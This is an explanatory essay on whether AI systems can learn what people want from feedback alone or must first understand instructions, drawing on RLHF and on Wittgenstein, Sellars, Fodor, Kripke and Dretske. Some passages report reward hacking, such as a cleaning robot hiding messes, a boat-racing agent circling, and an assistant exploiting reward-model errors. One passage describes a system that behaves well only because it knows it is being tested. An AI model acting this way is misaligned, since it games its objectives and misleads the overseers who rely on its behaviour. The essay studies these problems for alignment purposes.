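# Can a machine learn what people want from feedback alone, or must it first understand instructions?

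## The question and its terms

Developers often train AI systems on human judgement. A person approves or disapproves of what a system has done, and training then makes the approved behaviour more likely. Each judgement is only a "good" or a "bad", a score, or a choice between two answers, and it usually conveys only a small part of what the person wants. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a learner can work out what people want from such feedback alone, or whether it must already understand that someone is telling it what to do.

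Suppose a household robot hears its owner say "tidy up". There are four cups on the kitchen table. The robot puts them in a cupboard, and the owner smiles and says "well done". The praise might have been for any of these:

- cups in the cupboard, in which case tomorrow's dirty cups belong there too;
- an empty table, in which case the newspaper and the car keys should follow the cups;
- a pleased owner, in which case a joke would have done as well;
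- the owner not seeing the cups, in which case the space behind the sofa is as good as the cupboard.

All four readings were true that evening, so the praise fits each of them equally well, and a hundred more evenings like it would not help to tell them apart. An evening when only some of the readings are true would help, such as one when the robot hides the cups behind the sofa and the owner finds them and scolds it. But someone has to arrange that evening, and if the owner never looks behind the sofa, the praise will support the wrong reading. "A pleased owner" is even harder to rule out. The owner praises when pleased, so a robot that has learned to please will behave like one that has learned to tidy for as long as praise and tidiness go together.

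Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for an environment free of messes. It might switch off its own vision, cover the messes with something opaque, or hide from people who could point out new ones. This is usually called *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the people who set the task did not intend. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recounts a real case in which an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing computer game went round in circles and never finished the race.

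This can happen even when a score is not badly wrong. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking (2022)* describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the bedroom and kitchen together. A simplified reward that counts only the attic gives 1 and 0, so a robot following it would choose the attic, which is the worse result. In this example, hacking is possible exactly when the true and simplified rewards rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

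The robot could ask what its owner wants, but it would have to know what to ask about. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes a system that has learned from labelled examples that happy people are good and suffering people bad. It spends its first week asking the programmers about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and only much later asks whether the happy-looking figures need to have brains. A human helper in the kitchen would not have this problem, because the helper knows what cups are for, what "tidy" means, and that the owner spoke in order to get something done. The dispute is over how much of this knowledge a machine needs before it can learn the rest from praise.

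### Reward, feedback, instruction, intention

*Reward* is a number, and training adjusts a learning system to make that number larger. *Feedback* is any signal that expresses a person's judgement of behaviour. People often use the two words interchangeably, but a designer has to convert feedback into reward, for example by deciding that "well done" counts as +1.

An *instruction* is an utterance or sign that says what is to be done. "Tidy up" is an instruction, but "well done" is not. "Cups left on the table get broken" is a description, though a helper might respond to it by tidying up. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) compared instructions with descriptions using a simulated mushroom forager. An instruction named the mushroom to pick, while a description gave the value of one feature, for example that blue is worth −2. Instructions helped the forager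 more when only the patch in front of it counted, and descriptions helped more when it had to keep choosing alone in patches the speaker had not seen.

An *intention* is what a person is trying to bring about, and it nearly always includes more than they say. The owner wants the cups unbroken and within reach but doesn't say so. Gabriel distinguishes a machine that does "what I instruct it to do" from one that does "what I intend it to do". He illustrates the danger of the first with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Gabriel suggests that to do what people intend, a machine may need a complete model of human language and interaction, including the institutions and practices that let people understand what a term implies.

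*Value learning* is acquiring, from evidence people supply, a representation of what they want that guides action. A robot that keeps accurate notes on its owner's wishes is not value learning if nothing it does depends on them. Writers differ on how much "what they want" includes. An online essay, *What is ambitious value learning?*, sets the aim at capturing "what humans care about" in full; a robot that learned one household's idea of tidiness would be doing value learning on a small scale. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment (2025)*, a review of the field, found that researchers use values, goals and preferences interchangeably for what AI should align with. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating these as the same. They hold that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, so a record of what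 someone preferred leaves out much of why they preferred it.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed a general plan to learn a reward function from the user's feedback, then train an agent to maximise it. They explicitly assumed that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data. They were optimistic about this because most humans can learn what others want. But most humans who can do this can also use language, so the comparison does not settle whether feedback alone would have been enough for them.

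The best-known way to teach a machine what people want through feedback is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers use to turn language models into assistants.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not behave like an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties.

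Developers then show the model examples of questions with good answers, and it learns to answer questions instead of continuing the text. Lambert treats a model that can follow user questions as the starting point of RLHF.

Next, people compare answers. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), takes an example from a public dataset in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that offices change hands and that it is wise to check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, but might have done so because of the right name, the longer reply, the politeness or the advice to check.

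From many such choices developers fit a *reward model*, a model that predicts how a person would score an output. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the formula gives A an 88% chance. If they score 103 and 101, the chance is still 88%. So comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, not the scores themselves. Statisticians call these differences *identifiable*, meaning that enough data of this kind would determine them.

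The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and an assistant pushed hard enough towards high scores will learn to exploit the reward model's errors. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers without human judgment.

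Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing its final layer with a part that outputs a single number. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the language model turns each question and answer into a long list of features (12,288 numbers in the case of GPT-3), and the human comparisons only determine how much each feature counts. The feedback therefore selects among distinctions the model learned in pretraining, and does not have to teach the difference between a correct name and a polite one. The success of RLHF is good evidence that feedback can steer a pretrained model, but weak evidence about a model without pretraining.

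### Grades of understanding

"The robot understands the instruction" can mean at least three things, and people on different sides of the dispute often mean different ones.

The least demanding form of understanding is *telling signals apart*. The robot clears the table when told "tidy up" and fetches a mop when told "wash the floor". Two different whistles would work as well as these phrases. LaCroix (2022) points out in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that such simple signalling systems are everywhere in nature, from bacteria to bees to primates.

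*Reading the task* is a more demanding grade, in which the robot takes the signal to specify something to be done and can handle combinations it has never met. Having learned "put the cups in the cupboard" and "put the books on the shelf", it can put the cups on the shelf. This relies on a property of language that LaCroix calls compositionality, which means that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they fit together. Some combinations are easy, since a "blue cup" is a thing that is both blue and a cup. "Everything except the blue cup" is harder, because "except" doesn't refer to anything in the kitchen and only changes what the other words refer to. Machine-learning researchers test for this grade directly. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) expect an effective instruction-following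 agent to handle instructions it did not see in training.

*Reading the speaker* is recognising that a person means something by the signal. A slip of the tongue can test for this. Suppose the owner nods at the cupboard but says "put the cups in the fridge". A robot that reads only the task will put them in the fridge, while one that reads the speaker will use the cupboard or ask.

The mushroom study models the difference with simple mathematics. Sumers and colleagues define a literal listener, which uses only the conventional meanings of words. If told to pick a certain mushroom, it picks that one, or picks at random if that mushroom is not in the patch. Their pragmatic listener works backwards from the words to what the speaker wants. For each set of wants the speaker might have, it calculates how likely someone with those wants would be to say those words, and it favours the wants that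 make them likely. People often do something similar. If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, Bob infers that she left a few, because "all" would have been more exact if she had finished them. The method has two limits that matter to the dispute. Both listeners start with the meanings of words, so the model doesn't explain how a learner acquires them. And if the pragmatic listener's assumptions about the speaker are wrong, its conclusions will be wrong too.

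None of these grades includes a motive to comply. A teenager may understand "tidy up" perfectly and still not do it. Soares makes the point with evolution, noting that people have worked out what natural selection "intended" sex for and still use contraceptives. Similarly, a machine could be clever enough to grasp what its makers want and have no tendency to do it, unless they also built it to pursue what it grasps. A machine can also comply with very little understanding. For example, a robot can clear the table every evening when all it does is tell one noise from another. Whether a machine complies is therefore poor evidence of whether it understands, and an experimenter who wants to study either has to vary them separately.

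### Three answers

One answer, summed up in the slogan "reward is enough", is that a machine can learn what people want from reward alone. On this view, a learner given enough praise and scolding in enough kitchens will come to understand tidiness, owners and eventually words, because understanding them earns the reward.

Another view is that a machine must understand instructions first. On this view, praise cannot show the learner which reading of the evening with the cups is right unless it already believes the owner asked for something. LaCroix defends a strong version, arguing that any robust alignment of values, whether between people or between people and machines, requires linguistic communication.

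The remaining answer requires less of the learner at the start. It need not know any words, but it must treat feedback as a message. A learner that takes *feedback as reinforcement* treats praise as a good to be collected, so it sensibly tries to get more of it. With *feedback as communication*, the learner treats praise as a sign of which behaviour the teacher wants, and it can then reason about why the owner spoke just as the cupboard door closed. Human teachers may well expect their feedback to be taken as communication. Sumers and colleagues remark that people do not typically provide reinforcement in the classical sense.

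A machine that treats praise as a message is already interpreting the speaker a little, even without words. How far this differs from requiring prior understanding depends on where the machine gets that assumption. If a designer has to build it in, then reward was not enough, but if the machine can learn it by pursuing reward, feedback alone may still be enough.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the question. Philosophical arguments address whether any amount of correction can determine what a sign means. Mathematical proofs can show that a certain kind of feedback leaves certain wants undetermined however much of it there is, but only under stated assumptions about the person giving it. Experiments on people who teach with rewards can show whether teachers intend a message, but not that a machine would receive it. Reports of people who reached adulthood without a language,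 and studies of *homesign*, the gestures a deaf child develops with a hearing family when no sign language is available, come closest to separating wants and cooperation from words. But these people have human brains and years of shared family life, so their cases may show that a conventional language is unnecessary without showing that reward alone is enough. Machines trained from reward with no language at all are the cleanest test of whether feedback alone can work. Language models are the most capable learners trained with human feedback, but all of them had read a vast amount of text before they received any feedback.

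## Philosophical arguments about learning meaning from training

Philosophers argued about whether training can teach meaning long before language models existed. Their usual example is a child learning to talk. Nobody can explain a first word to a child in words, yet almost every child learns to talk, so some kind of training must be enough for humans. Philosophers disagree about what the child already has that lets the training work.

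### Pointing and training

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) begins with a passage from Augustine's *Confessions*. Augustine recalled how his elders named an object and moved towards it. He could tell what they wanted from their faces, glances and tone of voice, so he worked out which thing each sound stood for and then used the sounds to express his own wishes.

Wittgenstein objects that pointing does not show what kind of thing the speaker is naming. If a teacher points at two nuts and says "That is called 'two'", a learner might take "two" as the name of that pair of nuts. A learner might likewise mistake a person's name for the name of a colour, or even of a compass point. The teacher can prevent the first mistake by saying "This number is called 'two'", but only if the learner knows the word "number", and explaining that word takes more words.

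Similarly, pointing to a chess piece and saying "This is the king" is a useful explanation for someone who has learned the rules without seeing the pieces. It can also help someone who has played other board games, because she already knows what a game piece is. Anyone else learns only that a certain sound goes with a certain object.

Augustine's child therefore resembles a foreigner, who already has a language but not the local one. A foreigner thinks in terms of numbers, colours and names, so he can guess what someone means by pointing, though he will sometimes guess wrong. Augustine assumed that the infant could think this way before learning any language. Wittgenstein was suspicious of the idea of thought before language, and later in the book he doubts the testimony of Ballard, a deaf man who remembered thinking before he had any language.

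In Wittgenstein's alternative, the child learns by training, without explanation. He imagines a builder and an assistant whose whole language is the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". When the builder calls "Slab!", the assistant brings one. Adults teach a child this language by pointing at slabs while saying the word, and by getting the child to repeat it and act on it. The pointing helps only as part of this routine, and with different training it would have produced a different understanding. Wittgenstein compares the pointing to a lever, which is a brake lever only when it is connected to the rest of the brake. He also asks whether someone who acts on "Slab!" in the right way doesn't already understand it.

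Training could plausibly teach a language of four calls, though the assistant may only be telling signals apart. Wittgenstein then enlarges the language. On hearing "d—slab—there", the assistant must take one slab for each letter from a to d, match the slabs to a colour sample, and carry them to where the builder is pointing. A child learning this language must learn the letters by heart and learn what to do with them. This is closer to working out a task from words, but Wittgenstein still describes it as a result of training.

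Feedback is part of this training. Later in the book, Wittgenstein describes teaching a pupil by examples and practice, and guiding him with signs of agreement, rejection and encouragement. The pupil must already have certain natural reactions. Wittgenstein imagines someone who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist. Pointing more firmly would not correct him, because he would follow the firmer gesture backwards too. Human children mostly react to gestures and examples as their teachers do, so a few words and smiles can teach them a lot. The argument is compatible with feedback teaching meaning to a learner with the right reactions, but it is no reason to expect a machine to have them.

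### A regress of rules

Languages have rules, and it is natural to think that a child learns to talk by learning to obey them. Sellars (1954), in *Some Reflections on Language Games*, argued that this leads to an impossible result:

1. Learning a language is learning to obey its rules.
2. To obey a rule, a person must understand what it says.
3. A rule about how to use a word is a sentence about that word, so understanding the rule takes a language for talking about the first language.
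4. Learning that further language means learning to obey its rules, which takes yet another language, and so on without end.

If this argument were right, nobody could learn a first language. The easiest fix is to replace "obey" with "conform to" in the first step. Conforming to a rule only means behaving as it says, whether or not one understands it, so no further language is needed.

Sellars thought this repair conceded too much. Salt dissolves in water, and so conforms to the rule "dissolve when put in water", but the rule has nothing to do with why it dissolves. A child who happened to say "red" whenever something red was in view would conform too, without speaking English. Something has to connect the rule with the behaviour, but it can't be the learner's understanding of the rule, because that would bring back the regress.

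Sellars's solution was *pattern-governed behaviour*, which shows a pattern because something has selectively strengthened what fits the pattern and weakened what doesn't. The individual need not intend the pattern or know about it. His example is the dance by which bees tell each other where food is. No bee plans the dance. It exists because natural selection favoured bees whose movements sent others to the right place.

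Parents can deliberately shape a child's behavior to fit a pattern, as natural selection shaped the behavior of bees. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, describes trainers who think that a certain pattern ought to appear in a child's speech and therefore do what is likely to produce it. In his words, "Trainees conform to ought-to-be's because trainers obey corresponding ought-to-do's." For example, parents might smile when a child calls a tomato red and shake their heads when the child calls a lime red. After enough of this, the child says "red" in response to red things. The rule for using "red" helps explain this behavior because the parents had it in mind, even though the child did not.

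Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, explains two sorts of rule. The first is about what someone should do, such as "If one has made a promise, one ought to keep it", and following it requires understanding it. The second is about how things should be, such as "Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour". A clock can meet or fail this standard without understanding anything, because its designer, maker and keeper see to it that it strikes on time. On Sellars's account, the rules that give words their meaning are mostly of the second sort, so a beginner can meet them before understanding any of them.

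Saying "red" at red things is only part of what a child has to learn. Sellars held that a speaker must also learn to move from one sentence to another, such as from "lightning" to "thunder soon", and from words to action, such as raising one's hand after saying "I will now raise my hand". A speaker must also learn not to combine certain sentences. Someone who was seriously disposed to say "It is raining and it is not raining" would not mean by those words what other people mean. A parrot that had learned to say "red" at tomatoes would have learned only the link from things to words.

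These moves remain pattern-governed in adults. In an example from Sellars, Jones infers "No non-mortals are men" from "All men are mortal". Smith reaches the same sentence by reasoning that, because he is entitled to state the first, he is entitled to state the second. Only Jones draws the inference, since Smith is reasoning about what he may say, which itself requires ordinary inference.

The regress is a serious problem for the view that every learner must understand instructions before training can teach it anything, because on that view no child could learn a first language. Sellars also gives feedback a large role, since selective strengthening produces the pattern. But the trainers in his story already have a language, know which pattern they want, and can correct a child on purpose. The child must also come to talk about talk, criticise what others say, and eventually train itself.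 Sellars says that more training of the same kind brings this about, but he doesn't show that it could.

### Whether a learner can test what it cannot think

Parents can strengthen a child's response to red things only if the child can respond to red things as a group. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor went further and argued that a learner must already have a concept before evidence can teach it. *Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis, 2002) explains his argument with an experiment similar to training by feedback. An experimenter asks someone to sort cards by whether they are "flurg", which means green, and says only "right" or "wrong" after each answer. The subject may first guess that "flurg" means circular, and a green circle will seem to confirm this. She drops the guess when she calls a red circle flurg and is told "wrong", and she eventually settles on green. But to consider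 that "flurg" might mean green, and to notice that the cards supporting this are green, she must already have the concept of green, so she has learned only a new word for it.

*Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005) is a transcript of a symposium at which Fodor restated his argument about concept learning. In the original version, from 1975, he argued that learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses. Nobody can learn simple concepts, those not built out of other concepts, in this way, because the hypotheses are made of them. Since he held that most concepts are simple, he concluded that people do not learn most of their concepts.

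The third step is the surprising one, and Fodor defended it by trying to define the verb "to paint". Covering a surface with paint isn't enough, because an exploding paint factory covers bystanders without painting them. Requiring that a person do the covering doesn't help, since someone who kicks over a bucket has not painted her shoes. Requiring an intention fails too, because Michelangelo intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but he was painting a picture on it, not painting the ceiling. If covering the surface must be the main intention, the definition still wrongly counts him as painting his brush each time he dips it in paint. Laurence and Margolis suggest that some of these oddities may come from how people talk rather than from what "paint" means, but nobody has found it easy to finish the definition.

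At the symposium Fodor dropped the third step. Suppose "bachelor" just means "unmarried man". To test that hypothesis, a learner has to think about being an unmarried man, and anyone who can think about that already has the concept of a bachelor. So even definable concepts can't be learned. Most psychologists would reply that having a concept means being able to sort things correctly. Fodor thought that sorting depends on already having the concept, because people sort things by thinking about which things are which.

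He did not conclude that all concepts are present at birth, because experience might produce a concept without teaching it, as when a young bird imprints on its mother. This weakens the philosopher Hilary Putnam's objection that evolution could not have supplied the concept of a carburettor because it could not have foreseen carburettors.

The part of Fodor's argument that matters for learning from feedback is that right-or-wrong answers only let a learner choose among hypotheses. Suppose the cards have three colours and three shapes, which makes nine kinds. "Flurg" could mean any division of the nine into yes and no, so it has $2^9 = 512$ possible meanings. Each answer about a new kind of card halves the number left, so nine answers leave one. Now suppose some cards also have a border, which makes eighteen kinds and $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ possible meanings. If the experimenter has shown only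 cards without a border, the same nine answers leave 512. A learner who cannot see borders will think it knows what "flurg" means, while one who can see them will know nothing yet about the bordered cards. The blog post *Fodor on concepts* (2013) makes the general point that a theory of learning explains how a learner moves around a space of hypotheses but not where the space came from.

Several replies accept that the learner must start with something but deny that this must include the concept it ends up with. In *Precis of the origin of concepts*, Carey (2011) holds that the learner must start with more than sensation, since nobody can express what "cause", "good", "seven" or "dog" means by describing how things look, sound and feel. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, Carey (2014) argues that children nevertheless go beyond what they start with, through a process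 she calls Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

Counting is her best-known example. A young child first learns to recite "one, two, three, four, five" like a rhyme, then connects the first three words, one at a time, to sets of one, two and three things. Eventually the child notices that each next word goes with adding one more thing. This gives a meaning to "seven", which until then was only a placeholder in the recited list, since the child had no idea of exactly seven.

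*Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?*, an essay on the website Cognition and Culture, raises two difficulties that go back to Fodor: it isn't clear what makes a concept new, or how a child could use only the concepts she already has to give new meaning to words that don't yet mean anything to her. If she can think "one more than the last number", Fodor would say that she already had what she needed. That seems right, but a child can have the materials for a thought without having had the thought. The difference matters to a teacher because a child who has the materials still needs adults to supply the counting list.

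Laurence and Margolis reply more directly, using Fodor's own theory of concepts, in which a mental symbol means *dog* because of a causal link between dogs and the symbol. The person need not believe anything in particular about dogs, so learning the concept means acquiring the link. Laurence and Margolis call whatever maintains the link a *sustaining mechanism*. A child might see a dog, remember its shape and movements, and assume that some hidden nature makes it the kind of thing it is. From then on, dogs trigger the new symbol, and the child is ready to find out that some things that look like dogs are not dogs. She never tested the hypothesis that the symbol means *dog*, though she did need the ability to notice shape and movement and a readiness to believe in kinds with hidden natures.

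The developmental psychologist Jean Mandler, who spoke after Fodor at the symposium, thought that babies begin by redescribing what they see, not by testing hypotheses. On her account, they do this using about sixteen innate notions of space and motion, such as *container*, *contact* and *start of a path*. They first understand an animal as something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance, and only later distinguish dogs from other animals.

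Another reply accepts that people learn concepts by testing hypotheses but denies that this is circular. *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) argues that Fodor confused doing something with being able to do it. A beginner can hit the bullseye with one lucky dart without having the ability to hit bullseyes. Similarly, a mind that generates hypotheses partly at random might form a thought involving a new concept without yet having the concept, which is a lasting ability. If the evidence then favours the hypothesis, the learner can keep it and use it again. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) also concludes that people learn new concepts in an important sense, which it defines using computer science and information theory. In programming, for comparison, a few basic instructions are enough to write any program, but a machine that has those instructions does not yet have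 a program that sorts mail.

Laurence and Margolis warn that neural networks have no special advantage here, even though training adjusts a network's internal numbers and the network never states a hypothesis. Some networks build concepts out of features that a designer supplied, so the origin of those features still has to be explained. If Fodor is right, nothing can teach meaning, including an explanation in words, so his argument does not count against feedback in particular. The replies to him suggest a weaker conclusion, that feedback works on a learner that can already pick up the relevant differences or produce new ways of grouping things. The subject in the card experiment also knew that there was a rule to find and that "right" and "wrong" were about the rule, because the experimenter had asked her to sort the cards.

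### Plus and quus

Even a learner with all the right concepts has to choose among them from a limited number of corrections. Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to write the series 0, 2, 4, 6 and has done exercises with numbers up to about 1,000. Told to continue past 1,000, he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008. When the teacher protests, the pupil says he was going on in the same way. His earlier work was correct, so the teacher cannot point to a past mistake.

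The American philosopher Saul Kripke sharpened this into a paradox in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, which Kripke calls *quus*:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

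If she meant quus, the right answer to 68 + 57 is 5. All the sums she has done, and all the corrections she has received, fit both addition and quus. Correcting her on 68 + 57 would rule out quus, but not a similar function that first differs from addition at some larger number. Since there is always a larger number, no finite series of corrections can rule out every such function.

Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that she meant plus, even given everything she has done and everything that has gone through her mind. His question goes beyond the ordinary difficulty of guessing a rule from examples, and beyond the comparable results mathematicians have proved about how far a person's behaviour reveals her goals. Addition is simpler than quaddition, but simplicity only helps to choose between two possible facts, and the sceptic doubts that there is a fact to choose.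 She can't settle the question by recalling that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, because the sceptic will say that by "count" she meant "quount", which agrees with counting unless a heap contains 57 or more things.

The most popular answer is that she meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum if anyone asked. Kripke objected that her dispositions are finite as well, since some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. She is also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. If her dispositions determined what she meant, her mistakes would be correct answers to a slightly different function. The meaning of "plus" is supposed to determine what she should answer, not just what she would be disposed to answer.

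Kripke's own proposal, drawn from Wittgenstein, is to stop looking for such a fact about the individual. On his account, people say that someone means plus when her answers agree with theirs often enough for them to trust her with sums. Many readers of Wittgenstein think this concedes too much to the sceptic. They point to Wittgenstein's remark that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that shows in what people call "following the rule" and "going against it" in actual cases.

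If Kripke's argument works against feedback, it works equally well against instruction, so it does not favour a learner who understands instructions over one who has only had corrections. A teacher who says "add the two numbers, however large they are" is using words that the pupil also learned from a finite number of examples, and the pupil could take "however large" to have a limit. In practice, children go from small sums to large ones without trouble, because human beings find addition the natural way to continue. How a machine continues depends on its design and earlier training, so a teacher who has corrected its small sums can be confident about the large ones only as far as she knows about these.

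### What a history of reinforcement can fix

The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to find the missing fact in the history of training. He wanted to explain how something inside an animal or a machine could be *about* a thing in the world, and in particular how it could be wrong. A smoke detector that reliably goes off when there is smoke carries information about smoke. If it also goes off when there is steam, then strictly speaking it carries information about smoke-or-steam, so it has made no mistake. The *disjunction problem* is that any apparent error can be redescribed this way, as a correct report about a wider category.

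In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske proposed that learning supplies the standard for what counts as a mistake. Suppose an animal has an internal state that occurs when a berry is ripe, and eating brings a reward only then. Over time, the state comes to control eating because it occurred when berries were ripe. Dretske said that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating ripe berries. If a painted bead later triggers it, the state has failed to perform that function, and the animal has made a mistake.

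Dretske's theory is attractive to anyone who hopes that feedback can teach meaning. In his account, a history of feedback determines which uses are correct, and the learner doesn't need to know any language. Like Sellars, Dretske relies on selective strengthening, but he does not need trainers who have the rule in mind.

Fodor had already objected to an earlier version of the idea, in which a training period fixes the meaning and errors come later. Suppose the household robot has an internal state that comes on when it sees a cup, and the owner has praised it for putting cups away. A month later the state comes on at a small flowerpot. This is an error only if the state indicated cups during training. But a small flowerpot would have made the state come on during training too. It seems that the state indicated *cup or small flowerpot* all along, and that no flowerpot happened to appear during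 training.

Dretske's later theory addresses this by giving the state the job of indicating the condition that explains why the behaviour brought praise. The owner praised the robot for putting away cups, and no flowerpot ever helped to earn praise, so the state's job is to indicate cups. This works well when only one condition can explain the praise, but less well when several conditions always occurred together, as they did on the evening when the robot first put the cups away. Of those conditions, pleasing the owner is the most closely connected with praise. Applied strictly, the theory could therefore give the state the job of indicating what pleases the owner, which is the reading the owner was trying to avoid.

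Fodor's own solution, as Laurence and Margolis explain it, does not rely on training. On a dark night, a driver sees a large cat run across the road and thinks "dog". If dogs did not make her think "dog", cats in the dark would not either, but dogs would still make her think "dog" even if cats did not. On this account, the thought is about dogs because the link with cats depends on the link with dogs. If this is right, two learners with the same history of praise can mean different things, depending on what each would do in situations that never arose.

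Feedback can still teach some meanings despite the disjunction problem. For example, a trainer can put flowerpots on the table and scold the robot for moving them. But she can only do this for confusions she has thought of, and only where she can arrange for one condition to hold without the other. Otherwise, what the robot learns depends on which things it treats as alike. An owner and a human helper group things in much the same way, so the owner doesn't have to mention flowerpots.

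### Rule-following and AI

Philosophers have recently applied Wittgenstein's remarks on rules to AI. They start from the claim that no instruction, whether in English or in code, settles how it should be applied. An AI system told to reduce the number of people with cancer could do so by poisoning the water supply, and the instruction's wording doesn't rule this out. People rarely misunderstand each other this badly because they have similar psychology, belong to the same groups and have had similar training in how to use words and rules. On this view, more exact instructions are useful but always leave gaps, so developers should also train machines on how people actually apply rules, including when they bend them.

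Advocates of this approach think a machine is aligned with people if it acts as they would in new cases, even if it doesn't share their mental pictures or hold values as they do. This view fits Wittgenstein's suggestion that someone who responds to the order "Slab!" in the right way already understands it. It also means that developers can observe whether a machine is aligned.

The difficulty is that a system can perform as expected so far and differently later. Wittgenstein's pupil continued the series correctly up to 1,000 and then diverged. The philosophers who recommend this approach describe a system that behaves well because it has realised it is in a test, and it would perform the same in that test as a system that had learned what its makers wanted. Agreement in practice is a reasonable standard among people because those who have agreed on a thousand cases nearly always agree on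 the next one. Whether this is true of a machine depends on how it was built and trained, and Wittgenstein's arguments do not settle the question.

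## Arguments over whether reward can convey values without language

Wittgenstein's pupil had only exercises and his teacher's reactions to learn from. Some AI researchers expect a machine to do better with reward alone, provided it learns in a world so rich that earning much reward requires understanding a great deal, including what people say. Their critics object that such a machine could understand people well without adopting their values. Some of these critics think language is what's missing, while others think it would not help.

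### The case for reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that every ability people associate with intelligence serves to maximize reward in some environment. One of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, perhaps through scores from a person who checks the room now and then. To keep the score high, the robot has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and remember where they are. Although nobody rewards it for understanding language, doing so helps because conversation can warn it of mess to come. Social skill also helps, because the robot can encourage young children to make less mess.

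Silver and colleagues claim that abilities appear as by-products of pursuing something else, which is a bolder claim than saying a trainer could teach grammar by rewarding each grammatical sentence. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and nothing in between, and discovered new openings along the way. They expect language to arise similarly, because understanding "danger" helps an agent avoid harm, saying "fetch" gets a dog to bring it things, and negotiating gets it more to eat.

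This is hard to disagree with as a conditional claim, because if nothing can score highly in some world without language, then whatever scores highly there has language. But it doesn't show that a learner starting from nothing would get that far, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience it would need. They also accept that some knowledge must be there from the start, since a newborn gazelle cannot learn by trial and error to run from lions. A built-in readiness to treat praise as a message would therefore be compatible with their hypothesis. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the hypothesis altogether, denying that maximising reward explains language, knowledge or social intelligence. McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of course slides, suggests a milder version, "Interaction + Goals are enough", which leaves open where the goals come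 from.

Silver and colleagues think that the choice of reward may not matter much for intelligence. A squirrel that minimises hunger and a squirrel that minimises pain would both learn to see, move and handle things. By the same reasoning, a robot rewarded for a clean kitchen and a robot rewarded for its owner's praise would both learn to understand the owner, and that understanding would not show which goal each robot had. The social intelligence Silver and colleagues describe also includes bluffing and hiding information. AlphaZero's programmers didn't have to worry about this, because they wanted it to win at Go and winning was exactly what they rewarded.

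Two of the same researchers, Silver and Sutton, later suggested in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) how people could steer such a machine. They complain that human raters usually judge an action before seeing how it turns out, so an expert might reject an odd-looking cake recipe that people would have enjoyed. Silver and Sutton would rather reward the machine for the consequences, such as whether the person who ate the cake found it tasty. Their other examples of these *grounded* rewards include exam results, heart rate and carbon dioxide levels.

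No single measurement captures what a user wants, so one proposed system learns at two levels. The user states a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns it into a reward made from measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. At the lower level, the machine learns to increase that reward. At the top level, the user reports how satisfied she is, and the network changes the mix of measurements to satisfy her better. A small amount of user feedback can direct a large amount of learning.

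This plan still depends on language. The user says "improve my fitness", and something has to connect "fitness" with her heart rate and not with the fit of her clothes. A network might learn the connection from satisfaction reports alone, but Silver and Sutton do not argue that it would. A dog would be a purer case of learning without language. They remark that a dog learns entirely from experience, although people are part of that experience.

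### Whether the intended goal gets in

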